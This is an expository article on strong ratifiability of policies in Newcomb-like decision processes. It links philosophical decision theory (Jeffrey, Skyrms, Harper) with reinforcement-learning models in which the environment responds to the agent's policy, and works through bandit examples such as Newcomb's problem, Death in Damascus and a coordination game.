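# Strong and weak ratifiability of policies in Newcomb-like decision problems

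## Problems in which the environment responds to the policy

In a Newcomb-like decision problem, the outcome depends on how the agent is disposed to choose as well as on what it does. Typically, someone else has predicted the agent's behaviour and acted on the prediction beforehand. Ratifiability is a test for policies, or ways of choosing, in such problems. It comes from philosophical decision theory, and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error) now also use it. Roughly, a policy is strongly ratifiable if no available action would do better than the ones it selects, given an environment that responds to that policy. It is weakly ratifiable if the actions it selects do equally well in that environment, whether or not another action would do better. A precise definition requires a model of how the environment responds to the policy,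 and Newcomb's problem is the usual starting point.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay (Schmidtz and Wright 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already guessed the agent's choice. The opaque box holds the million if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

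| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. In each column, the lower entry is $1,000 higher than the upper one, so two-boxing pays more whatever the predictor did. The argument for taking one box is based on expected payoffs, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the choice. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing has one of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

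Dominance reasoning is not always reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He ignores that studying makes passing more likely. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about whether one-boxing bears on getting the million in the way that studying bears on passing the exam.

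Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. On this view the two cases differ, because the predictor has finished and the agent can no longer change what is in the box. Let c be the agent's probability that the million is there. The act has no influence on c, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × c and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × c + $1,000. An agent who follows CDT therefore takes both boxes for any value of c. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be evidence of the best expected outcome. One-boxing is excellent evidence that the million is there, so an agent who follows EDT uses the 99% figures above and takes one box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness, since an act may be a good sign of a state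 that it does nothing to bring about.

One-boxers point out that they tend to leave with more money. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem is unusual in that it rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial reconciliation in which a causal decision theorist can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes the prediction, and still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are on the table. This position assesses the disposition and the act separately, and the formal model distinguishes them from the outset.

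### Policies, actions and the formal model

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation, or *state*, the agent may be in. The probability of taking action a in state s is written π(a | s). An agent that decides by tossing a fair coin has the policy "one-box with probability ½, two-box with probability ½", but it takes only one action each time it decides. Two agents with different policies may therefore take the same action, and a predictor who knows an agent's policy perfectly may still be unable to predict how the coin will land. The *support* of a policy in a state is the set of actions it takes there with positive probability. A deterministic policy gives one action in each state probability 1, so its support there contains only that action.

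Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, built their model by altering the Markov decision process (MDP), which is the standard model in reinforcement learning. In an MDP the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state, and the chances of each reward and each next state depend on the current state and the action alone. Their Newcomb-like decision process (NDP) has these components:

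- S, a finite set of states, and A, a finite set of actions;
- T, a transition function, which gives a random next state from the current state, the action taken *and the policy π*;
- R, a reward function, which gives a random, bounded reward from the state, the action, the next state *and the policy π*;
- γ, a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, so that a reward i steps ahead counts for γ^i of its face value.

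An NDP adds only the dependence on π. Because π here means the whole rule, the current reward can even depend on what the agent would do in a state it never reaches.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) presents a closely related model, in which the learner's policy also affects both rewards and transitions. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) treats ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which rewards and transitions are the same for every policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a special case of NDPs in the same way.

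In the performative framework, fixing a policy π and the environment's response to it leaves an ordinary MDP, which Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, writes as M(π). The *q-value* q_π(a | s) is the true expected discounted reward in M(π) of taking action a in state s once and following π for all later actions. The environment still responds to π even though the agent departs from it for that one step.

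The functions T and R take the action and the policy as separate inputs, and Bell and colleagues specify them even where π(a | s) = 0. So q_π(a | s) has a value for every action, including actions that π never takes. For an agent certain to one-box, the q-value of two-boxing is what the agent would get by taking both boxes just once, when the predictor had predicted one-boxing. EDT does not readily provide such a value, because calculating the probability of a full box conditional on two-boxing requires dividing by the probability of two-boxing, which is zero for this agent.

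An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected discounted reward, taking into account the environment's response to each policy. A policy π is therefore evaluated in M(π) and an alternative π′ in M(π′), whereas q-values compare actions within a single environment. Chen and Huang's value function has one label for the policy the agent runs and another for the policy that shaped the environment, and optimality concerns the case where the two match. In an NDP, unlike in an MDP, the optimal policy may also depend on where the agent is likely to start. This is because the environment responds to the policy as a whole, so behaviour that increases reward in one state can reduce it in another, and how much that matters depends on which states the agent will visit.

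Some NDPs could equally well be modelled as games in which the agent commits to a strategy and another player responds to it. Game theory usually assumes that the other player chooses the best available response, but an NDP doesn't require this. Bell and colleagues want this flexibility because people often respond to others' habits without calculating, and based on a simplified picture of those habits.

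### Newcomb's problem as a bandit

An NDP with only one state is a *bandit problem*, normally with γ = 0, so that only the immediate reward matters. Bell and colleagues give a bandit version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 when full. Let p be the probability that the policy one-boxes. The opaque box is full with probability p and empty with probability 1 − p, as if the predictor sampled one action from the agent's policy and filled the box only if that action was to one-box.

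One-boxing then yields 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its q-value is 10p. Two-boxing yields 15 with probability p and 5 otherwise, so its q-value is 15p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 10p. Two-boxing is better by exactly 5 whatever the policy is. The policy as a whole takes the first action with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, and earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

This is highest at p = 1. The optimal policy is to one-box always.

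| Probability of one-boxing, p | q-value of one-boxing | q-value of two-boxing | What the policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing is the better action in every row, yet the policy's value rises as it one-boxes more. This happens because raising p has two effects. It shifts probability from two-boxing to one-boxing, which is worth 5 less, and this lowers the policy's value by 5 per unit of p. It also makes the opaque box more likely to be full, which raises the value of both actions by 10 per unit of p. The net gain is 5 per unit of p. Q-values reflect only the first effect, because they are calculated with the environment's response to π held fixed. More generally, if the transparent box is worth t and a full opaque box is worth m, two-boxing is always better by t and the policy's value is t + (m − t)p, so one-boxing with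 certainty is optimal whenever m exceeds t.

Bell and colleagues compare this with a self-driving car. Careful driving may look best in a trial where other drivers cannot tell which style the car is using that day. But once they know that such cars are always careful, they cut in more often, and careful driving loses much of its advantage.

The bandit version differs from most tellings of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor foresees the *action* with some fixed accuracy, even if the agent tries to randomise. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary MDP can represent that more common version. The million arrives 99% of the time after one-boxing and 1% of the time after two-boxing, so the reward depends only on the action, and the better action and the better policy coincide. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, which can at least act pseudo-randomly while someone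 with the source code can work out the distribution they draw from. That seems right for an agent that does randomise. Because the split between action and policy depends on how one models the predictor, results about NDPs do not automatically apply to every problem called Newcomb's problem.

### Continuity

An NDP is *continuous* if T and R are continuous in the policy, meaning that a small enough change in the action probabilities produces only a small change in the chances of each transition and reward. The bandit above is continuous, since the chance of a full box is p. Nozick's version is discontinuous because his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone expected to randomise, so the box goes from full to empty as soon as p falls below 1.

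Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists for any given distribution over starting states. Expected reward is then a continuous function of the policy, and a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a closed and bounded set, such as the set of possible policies. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose the predictor fills the box unless the agent is certain to two-box. A policy that one-boxes with probability p > 0 then has an expected reward of 10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 5p. This increases as p shrinks but drops to 5 at p = 0, so no policy is optimal.

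Bell and colleagues think it is realistic in many cases to assume that the environment responds continuously to the policy. Even someone with an agent's source code will often have to estimate its action probabilities by running it repeatedly, and the probability of each estimate varies continuously with the true probabilities. Mandal is less willing to assume continuity when the environment contains other agents, because their best replies can change abruptly when the policy changes slightly. The assumption therefore looks safer for a predictor who samples the agent's actions than for a rival who always picks the best reply.

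### Why the Bellman equation fails

In an MDP, an optimal policy satisfies the *Bellman optimality equation*. In one common form, the equation sets the value of each state under the optimal policy equal to the highest q-value of any action there. If some action had a q-value higher than the state's value under a policy, the agent could do better by switching to that action, so the policy would not be optimal. Many learning methods rely on this by repeatedly estimating the value of each action and moving towards the best one.

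The argument assumes that an action's q-value stays the same when the agent changes its policy to take that action. In an NDP it may not, and Bell and colleagues point out that the equation fails in Newcomb's problem. The optimal policy, p = 1, earns 10, while the highest q-value is 15, for two-boxing. Two-boxing earns 15 only if the agent's policy is to one-box. If the agent adopts two-boxing as its policy, the predictor responds and the q-value of two-boxing falls to 5. The equation holds only for the worst policy, p = 0, where the policy's value, 5 + 5p, equals the highest q-value, 5 + 10p.

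The same gap appears in more general settings in work on performative reinforcement learning. Mandal and colleagues introduced the idea of a *performatively stable* policy, one that is optimal within the environment it induces. Chen and Huang stress that such a policy can earn less than the best available policy once the environment's response is taken into account. In the box example, an agent that starts out committed to one-boxing and then re-optimises against the environment it finds will switch to two-boxing in a single step. Its earnings then fall from 10 to 5, and it has no reason to switch back.

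## Where ratifiability comes from and why it was proposed

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed ratifiability as a repair to evidential decision theory. He had published a leading version of that theory in 1965, in the first edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He added the idea of a ratifiable act to the second edition, in 1983, in response to Newcomb's problem.

### Jeffrey's theory and its difficulty

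In Jeffrey's original theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest *desirability*. The desirability of an act A is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each state of the world weighted by its probability given that the agent does A:

V(A) = Σ_j pr(K_j | A) × V(A & K_j)

Here K_1, K_2 and so on are the possible states, and V(A & K_j) is the value of doing A in state K_j. The formula contains no causal terms, which Jeffrey counted as an advantage. It still gives the right answer for the student who wonders whether to study.

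The trouble comes when an act is evidence of a state it does not cause. Newcomb's problem has this feature, and Jeffrey works through a more everyday case in *Decision*, a later book chapter. In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher proposed that a gene might dispose people both to smoke and to develop cancer, so that smoking would be a sign of cancer risk and not a cause of it. Jeffrey treats this as science fiction, but suppose a smoker believes it and gives herself a 30% chance of having the bad form of the gene. People with the bad form continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For everyone else, the figures are 0.5 and 0.01. Her probability of cancer is then about 9.3% given that she continues and 2.5% given that she quits. If she cares enough about cancer, quitting has the higher desirability, even though she believes it would do nothing for her health.

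Jeffrey came to agree with causal decision theorists about such cases, including that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But he did not want to adopt their theory, and looked for a change to his own that would give the same answers without mentioning causes.

### The decision and the act

Jeffrey's remedy was to have agents evaluate their options using the probabilities they would have after making up their minds. An act is ratifiable if, on the hypothesis that the agent finally decides to perform it, no alternative has a higher desirability. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's summary: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

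Testing whether an act is ratifiable requires distinguishing between deciding on the act and performing it. An agent who supposes that she takes only one box cannot also ask how well she would do by taking both, because the two acts exclude each other. But she can suppose that she has *decided* to take one box and then ask about taking both, since something might stop her from carrying out her decision. Jeffrey's examples are a stroke that prevents a prisoner from confessing after he has decided to, and a secret dose of a truth drug that makes him confess after he has decided not to. A change of mind doesn't count, because the supposition is about the final decision. In Sobel's notation, Des stands for desirability and a* is the decision to do a. The act a is ratifiable when Des(a | a*) is at least as high as Des(b | a*) for every alternative b.

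Jeffrey applied the maxim to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects must each choose whether to confess. One prisoner's values are as follows.

| | Other prisoner confesses | Other prisoner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Confessing is better for the prisoner whatever the other prisoner does. But if he is nearly sure that they will act alike, silence has a desirability of about −1 and confessing one of about −4, so under Jeffrey's original rule he should stay silent. Suppose that, given his decision, his actual act provides no further evidence about the other prisoner. If he has decided to stay silent, the other prisoner is almost certainly staying silent too, and confessing would be worth about 0 against −1 for silence, so silence is not ratifiable. If he has decided to confess, the other is almost certainly confessing too, and confessing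 is ratifiable because it is worth about −4 against −10 for silence.

The result depends on the assumption that a prisoner's decision is evidence about what the other prisoner does, but that whether he carries it out is no further evidence. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which this assumption fails, because whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably affect the other in the same way. If a prisoner decided to confess but ended up silent, his silence would be evidence that the other was silent too. Given a decision to confess, silence is therefore worth about −1 and confessing about −4, so confessing fails the test, and silence now passes. Jeffrey still thought that confessing was right, and he conceded in the 1983 edition that his maxim gives the right answer in many of the troublesome cases but not all.

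Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's variant is plausible, since it is hard to see why a stroke would affect both prisoners or neither. He offers a more natural counterexample. A cinema-goer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. She also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal signal when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that she will go to buy some only if the signal influences her. Staying in her seat is the sensible choice. But if we suppose she has decided to stay, going anyway would suggest that the signal had influenced her and that there was popcorn. Going then looks better than staying, so staying is not ratifiable. Going is ratifiable, because if she had decided to go, there would very probably be popcorn, and an accident that kept her in her seat would not be evidence against it.

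Jeffrey later acknowledged that the 1983 criterion fails in some cases. In *Decision* he goes further and argues that Newcomb problems are not really decision problems. In his view, a smoker who accepts Fisher's genetic hypothesis is trying to discover what her genes have already disposed her to do, and it is a mistake to call this a choice.

### Skyrms's definition

In both counterexamples, the agent's performance remains evidence about the world after the decision has been taken into account. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used a definition that avoids this. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, assumes that there are finitely many acts and states, that the acts have no influence on the states, and that the act and the state together determine the payoff. The causal expected utility of an act B uses the agent's unconditional probabilities for the states:

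U(B) = Σ_j pr(K_j) × V(B & K_j)

The utility of B on the supposition that A is chosen is

U(B | A) = Σ_j pr(K_j | A) × V(B & K_j)

**Definition.** An act A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

The supposition of A changes the probability of each state, but the payoffs are still those of B. This lets the agent evaluate B on the supposition of A without imagining that a stroke or a drug has interfered. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, notes that Jeffrey gave no formal definition and traces this one to a 1984 paper by the philosopher William Harper. Joyce (2009) uses a similar definition, in which the agent supposes they have *irrevocably* chosen the act.

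In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, the values of U are as follows.

| | Supposing one-boxing is chosen | Supposing two-boxing is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of one-boxing | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Utility of two-boxing | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Ratifiability compares the entries within each column. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both columns, so it is ratifiable and one-boxing is not. Jeffrey's original rule compares $990,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing, because V(A) equals U(A | A) under Skyrms's assumptions. The rule therefore evaluates each act under a different supposition about what the agent has chosen, which is why it ranks one-boxing higher.

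The definition also deals with van Fraassen's variant. Supposing that the prisoner confesses, the other prisoner has almost certainly confessed too, so confessing is worth about −4, compared with −10 for silence. In the popcorn case, the sensible act is now ratifiable, but so is the other, because popcorn is improbable supposing that the cinema-goer stays and probable supposing that she goes.

The drawback is that the agent must identify states that her acts don't influence, which takes the kind of causal judgement Jeffrey had hoped to avoid. Skyrms points out that an agent who can make this judgement could simply maximise causal expected utility. He finds ratifiability interesting mainly as a notion of equilibrium for a single agent's choice, and the case for ratifiability as a norm relies on this feature.

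### The argument from stability

When an agent settles on an act, she gains evidence about herself and about anyone who has predicted her. If the act is unratifiable, this evidence favours doing something else. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a game in which the agent receives these payoffs:

| | Opponent plays B1 | Opponent plays B2 |
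|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A1 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent plays A2 | 10 | 2 |

The opponent's best reply to A1 is B1, and to A2 it is B2. The players choose independently, but the agent is sure that the opponent will anticipate her choice and reply well to it. She therefore expects 3 if she plays A1 and 2 if she plays A2, so evidential decision theory favours A1. Once she settles on A1, however, she is sure that the opponent is playing B1, and switching to A2 would raise her payoff from 3 to 10. If she settles on A2, she expects B2, and switching to A1 would lower her payoff from 2 to 0.

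Harper concludes that only ratifiable options can be rational choices. Committing to an unratifiable act gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational, so in his view the choice cannot be a sound application of causal decision theory. He recommends choosing, from the ratifiable options, one with the highest causal expected utility, calculated with the agent's current probabilities.

This can conflict with maximising causal expected utility over all the options, as Harper acknowledges. He discusses an example, due to Skyrms, in which a very good predictor has placed money under three shells:

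- if he predicted that the agent would take shell 1, there are 10 cents under shell 1;
- if he predicted shell 2, there are $10 under shell 2 and $100 under shell 3;
- if he predicted shell 3, there are $20 under shell 3 and $200 under shell 2.

An agent who settles on shell 2 expects to find more under shell 3, and vice versa. Only shell 1, the one with 10 cents, is ratifiable, so she would choose it under Harper's rule. Yet unless she is already more than about 99.86% sure that the predictor expected shell 1, one of the other shells has a higher causal expected utility.

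Harper lets the agent randomise. If she takes shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, and her probabilities for the predictions match these proportions, either shell is worth about $73. She then has no reason to switch from one to the other, and the mixture is ratifiable. This makes the rule much more attractive in the shell game, but only for agents who can randomise and whose predictors respond in the right way. He accepts that his theory gives no recommendation where no act is ratifiable.

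The stability argument establishes that an agent who settles on an unratifiable act will, given what she then believes, prefer another act. It does not by itself establish that she was wrong to choose the first one, and Rabinowicz (1988), in *Ratifiability and stability*, denies that stability provides any reason for or against an option.

### Ratifiability and maximising expected utility

Skyrms proved two results that connect ratifiability with causal expected utility. One is about whether an agent who pursues a ratifiable act could perform an act that isn't best by her own utilities at the time. In the simplest kind of deliberation, this can't happen. Once the agent chooses a ratifiable act A and becomes certain that she will do it, her utilities become the ones she previously had on the supposition of A, and A is best by those.

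In real deliberation, the agent may revise her view of what each act would indicate about the world, so an act that was ratifiable at first may stop being so. Skyrms's theorem allows for this. Let deliberation run from time 0 to time 1, when some act A* reaches probability 1.

**Theorem.** Suppose the probabilities of the states conditional on the acts change continuously with time, and A* is ratifiable throughout some final stretch before time 1. Then A* maximises causal expected utility at time 1.

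The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some rival B has a higher utility than A* at time 1. A* has probability 1 at that time, so supposing A* leaves the utilities unchanged, and U(B | A*) is greater than U(A* | A*). Both quantities change continuously, so U(B | A*) must already have been greater shortly before time 1. But then A* was not ratifiable at that point, which contradicts the assumption.

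Ratifiability at the start of deliberation is thus not enough. The guarantee is also relative to the agent's beliefs at time 1, which depend partly on which act she has chosen. The theorem allows that she would have expected more from a different ratifiable act if she had chosen that one.

The other result assumes an agent who knows she will maximise expected utility. She is about to receive one of finitely many possible pieces of information, each with positive probability. The information could come from an experiment or from more thinking.

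**Ratifiability lemma.** Suppose the agent knows that she will update her probabilities by conditioning on the information and then choose an act that maximises causal expected utility. Suppose she also knows which act she will choose for each possible piece of information, including how she will break ties. Then she is certain that she will choose an act ratifiable by her *present* probabilities.

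To see why, suppose there are three possible results, and the agent would choose A after result 1 or 2 and B after result 3. A has the highest expected utility given each of results 1 and 2. It must also have the highest given "result 1 or 2", because each act's expected utility given the disjunction is a weighted average of its expected utilities given the two results, with the same weights for every act. For this agent, learning that she will choose A amounts to learning that result 1 or 2 will occur, so A is best on the supposition that she chooses A. The same reasoning applies to any act she has some chance of choosing, so unratifiable acts must have probability zero.

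Skyrms shows that these assumptions have large consequences. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with this self-knowledge must be certain from the outset that she will two-box. Calculating the desirability of one-boxing then requires conditioning on an event with probability zero, so its desirability is undefined and Jeffrey's original rule can no longer favour it. In a problem with no ratifiable act, no agent can satisfy the assumptions. The lemma therefore doesn't prove that every expected-utility maximiser performs ratifiable acts, because an agent may maximise expected utility without knowing in advance that she will do so or how she'll break ties.

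Skyrms found the same idea in a 1987 argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann. If every player in a game has this kind of self-knowledge, each is certain to choose a ratifiable act. A player told privately which act she was going to choose would then have no incentive to deviate from it, which is the defining condition of a correlated equilibrium. If the players also share the same probabilities and already know what they will do, they are at a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies.

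### The Nice Demon

A game can have several equilibria, some better for everyone than others. Ratifiability has the same limitation, as Skyrms's case of the Nice Demon illustrates. A demon has predicted whether the agent will choose Act 1 or Act 2, and she is certain that the prediction is correct. She receives 1 if she chooses Act 1 and the demon predicted it, 2 if she chooses Act 2 and the demon predicted it, and nothing if the prediction was wrong.

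| | Supposing Act 1 is chosen | Supposing Act 2 is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of Act 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of Act 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both acts are ratifiable. An agent who has settled on Act 1 is sure that the demon predicted Act 1, so she expects to lose by switching, even though she would have received twice as much if she had been disposed to choose Act 2.

Harper's rule then requires her to compare the two acts by her current probabilities. In Skyrms's version, she starts out 90% confident that the demon predicted Act 1. The causal expected utility is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for Act 1 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for Act 2, so she chooses Act 1. She would choose it whenever her probability that the demon predicted Act 1 was above 2/3. Jeffrey's original rule compares utilities of 1 and 2 and selects Act 2. A causal decision theorist can defend Act 1 by arguing that the prediction is already fixed and that,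 if it was probably Act 1, Act 2 would probably pay nothing. But the agent is confident of that prediction because she expects to choose Act 1, and expecting to choose Act 2 would have supported Act 2 equally well.

Skyrms used the same case against the hope that evidential and causal decision theory will always agree by the time an agent acts. The desirabilities of the two acts stay at 1 and 2 while the agent is undecided. At the moment of action, their causal utilities are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 2, depending on what she has chosen. His argument assumes that the probabilities of states given acts change continuously, and that the agent does not start to doubt the demon. If she did, a bettor could exploit the change by offering bets that she considers fair when she makes them but that together guarantee her a loss. Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in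 terms of counterfactual beliefs*, finds that the two theories coincide under certain restrictions on beliefs. Skyrms allows for something similar, since a defender of the hope could say that the relevant kind of agent should never have the starting beliefs in his example.

### The policy as the decision

Bell and colleagues apply the distinction between decision and act to Newcomb-like decision processes. They treat the agent's policy as the decision and the action sampled from it as the act. The q-value q_π(b | s) then plays the role of Skyrms's U(B | A). The policy π determines how the environment responds, just as supposing A determines the probability of each state, and the agent evaluates action b with that response held fixed.

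Philosophers had to consider accidents that make an agent's act differ from their decision, or rely on judgements about causal influence, to separate the effects of deciding from those of acting. An NDP models these effects separately, so the ratifiability test can compare the actions a policy selects with those it never selects.

The translation changes what the test measures. U(B | A) depends on the agent's own probabilities, which may be mistaken, whereas a q-value is the true expected reward whatever the agent believes. A policy can also randomise over several actions, so a test for policies has to examine every action that the policy selects with positive probability. Harper instead treats a random mixture as a single option and asks whether it is best on the supposition that the agent chooses it. The two approaches agree if randomising does not itself lower utility, because the expected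 utility of a mixture is then the weighted average of the utilities of its acts. This average can equal the highest available utility only if every act with positive weight has that utility.

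## Strong ratifiability: definition and worked tests

If we treat the policy as the decision, we can calculate whether it is ratifiable. Given how the environment responds to the policy, we compute the q-value of every action and check whether the policy uses only actions with the highest q-value. Bell and colleagues call a policy that passes this test *strongly ratifiable*, and they consider this version closer to what decision theorists mean by ratifiability.

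### The definition as a procedure

**Definition.** Let M be a set of states. A policy π is strongly ratifiable on M if, for every state s in M,

supp π(· | s) ⊆ argmax_a q_π(a | s).

(This M is unrelated to the environment M(π).) The left-hand side is the support of π in s, and the right-hand side is the set of actions with the highest q-value in s. Any action that π sometimes takes in s must therefore be at least as good as every action available in s, including those that π never takes.

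To test a policy:

1. Fix π, including its action probabilities in every state.
2. Let the environment respond to π, which leaves the ordinary Markov decision process M(π).
3. In M(π), calculate q_π(a | s) for each state s in M and every action a, whether or not π uses it.
4. Check that every action π uses in s has the highest q-value there.

Step 2 happens only once, so we judge an unused action b without working out how the environment would respond to a policy that takes b. As Mandal writes of performative reinforcement learning, the deviating policy "does not receive its own performative effect".

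A shortcut for step 4 is to compare the value of a state s under π with the highest q-value there. The value is the average of the q-values in s, weighted by π's action probabilities, so it equals the highest q-value only if every action with positive weight attains it. The policy therefore passes in s exactly when the two numbers are the same. In a bandit problem, the highest q-value minus the policy's value shows how far the policy is from passing. Mandal uses a gap of this kind to define approximate stability, which allows a shortfall of up to some chosen ε, whereas strong ratifiability allows no shortfall.

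### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

In the bandit version of Newcomb's problem, the q-value is 10p for one-boxing and 5 + 10p for two-boxing, where p is the probability that the policy one-boxes. If p is above zero, the policy sometimes takes an action that is worse by 5, so it is not strongly ratifiable. If p is zero, the policy always two-boxes, which has a q-value of 5, compared with 0 for one-boxing. Always two-boxing is therefore the only strongly ratifiable policy.

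The gap here is (5 + 10p) − (5 + 5p) = 5p. A policy that one-boxes 1% of the time has a gap of only 0.05, but it still fails. Always one-boxing, which is the optimal policy, has the largest gap.

The result is the same if the predictor fills the box with probability f(p) instead of p, for any function f. One-boxing is then worth 10f(p) and two-boxing 5 + 10f(p), so two-boxing is still better by 5 for every policy. The result therefore also holds under Nozick's rule against randomising.

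A different pattern appears in Death in Damascus, a story that Bell and colleagues take from a 1976 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Death will come for the agent tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and she dies if she and Death are in the same city. Death has already predicted her policy and chosen the city where he believes she will be.

Let d be the probability that her policy stays in Damascus. In the bandit version, Death goes to Damascus with probability d and to Aleppo with probability 1 − d, and surviving is worth 10. Staying has a q-value of 10(1 − d), since she survives if Death has gone to Aleppo, and fleeing has a q-value of 10d.

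| Probability of staying, d | q-value of staying | q-value of fleeing | What the policy earns | Strongly ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | No |

If she is certain to stay, Death is waiting in Damascus and fleeing would save her. If she is certain to flee, Death is waiting in the other city and staying would save her. An uneven mix makes one city safer but still sometimes sends her to the more dangerous one. Only d = ½ passes, because it makes the two cities equally dangerous.

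The policy earns d × 10(1 − d) + (1 − d) × 10d = 20d(1 − d), which is highest at d = ½. So the only strongly ratifiable policy is also the only optimal one, and it randomises. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

Bell and colleagues also use an asymmetric version, in which an agent who meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5. Fleeing is now worth 10d + 5(1 − d) = 5 + 5d, and staying is still worth 10(1 − d). The two are equal at d = ⅓, where each is worth about 6.67. Again, d = ⅓ is the only strongly ratifiable policy and the optimal one. The agent goes to Aleppo twice as often as she stays, because she gets 5 rather than 0 if she meets Death there.

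### Ties between actions

Equal q-values allow the agent to randomise in Death in Damascus, but not in every problem. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy takes a with probability θ, a gives a reward of ½ − εθ and b gives a reward of ½ + εθ, where 0 < ε < ¼.

At θ = 0 the policy takes only b, and both actions are worth ½. The policy passes because its support only has to be a subset of the best actions. But if the policy takes a even occasionally, b is better by 2εθ, and the policy fails. In an ordinary MDP, any mixture of equally good actions is as good as any other, but in an NDP each mixture is a different policy with its own environment and needs a separate test.

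Choosing b with certainty is the only strongly ratifiable policy in the example, but it isn't optimal. It earns ½ per step, while a policy with θ = ¼ earns slightly more, ½ + ε/8. The θ = ¼ policy isn't strongly ratifiable because, under it, b is better than a by ε/2.

### A coordination game

Several policies may pass the test, and their payoffs may differ greatly. Bell and colleagues illustrate this with a coordination game in which two players each choose a or b. Each player receives 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. The agent and its opponent draw their actions independently from the same policy.

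Let p be the probability of choosing a. An agent who chooses a gets 2 if the opponent does too, so a has a q-value of 2p. Similarly, b has a q-value of 1 − p. The policy earns

p × 2p + (1 − p) × (1 − p) = 3p² − 2p + 1.

| Probability of a, p | q-value of a | q-value of b | What the policy earns | Strongly ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 | No |
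| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |

The two deterministic policies are strongly ratifiable because each makes the action it selects the better one. They correspond to the two ratifiable acts in Skyrms's Nice Demon case, which has the same payoffs. The randomised policy with p = ⅓ is also strongly ratifiable, since the q-values are equal there.

This third policy earns ⅔, the minimum of 3p² − 2p + 1, so changing p in either direction would increase earnings. Yet against an opponent who still chooses action a one time in three, the agent gets ⅔ whichever action she chooses. The improvement comes entirely from the opponent's matching change, which the test leaves out.

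When the opponent follows the same policy π as the agent, an action's q-value is its expected payoff against π. Every action in the support of π then has the highest q-value if and only if π is a best reply to itself. For symmetric games of this kind, Bell and colleagues state that π is ratifiable if and only if (π, π) is a Nash equilibrium. The coordination game has three symmetric equilibria, including the one at p = ⅓, and their policies are the three that pass the test.

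### Ordinary Markov decision processes

In an ordinary MDP, where the environment doesn't respond to the policy, a policy is strongly ratifiable on every state if and only if it is optimal from every starting state.

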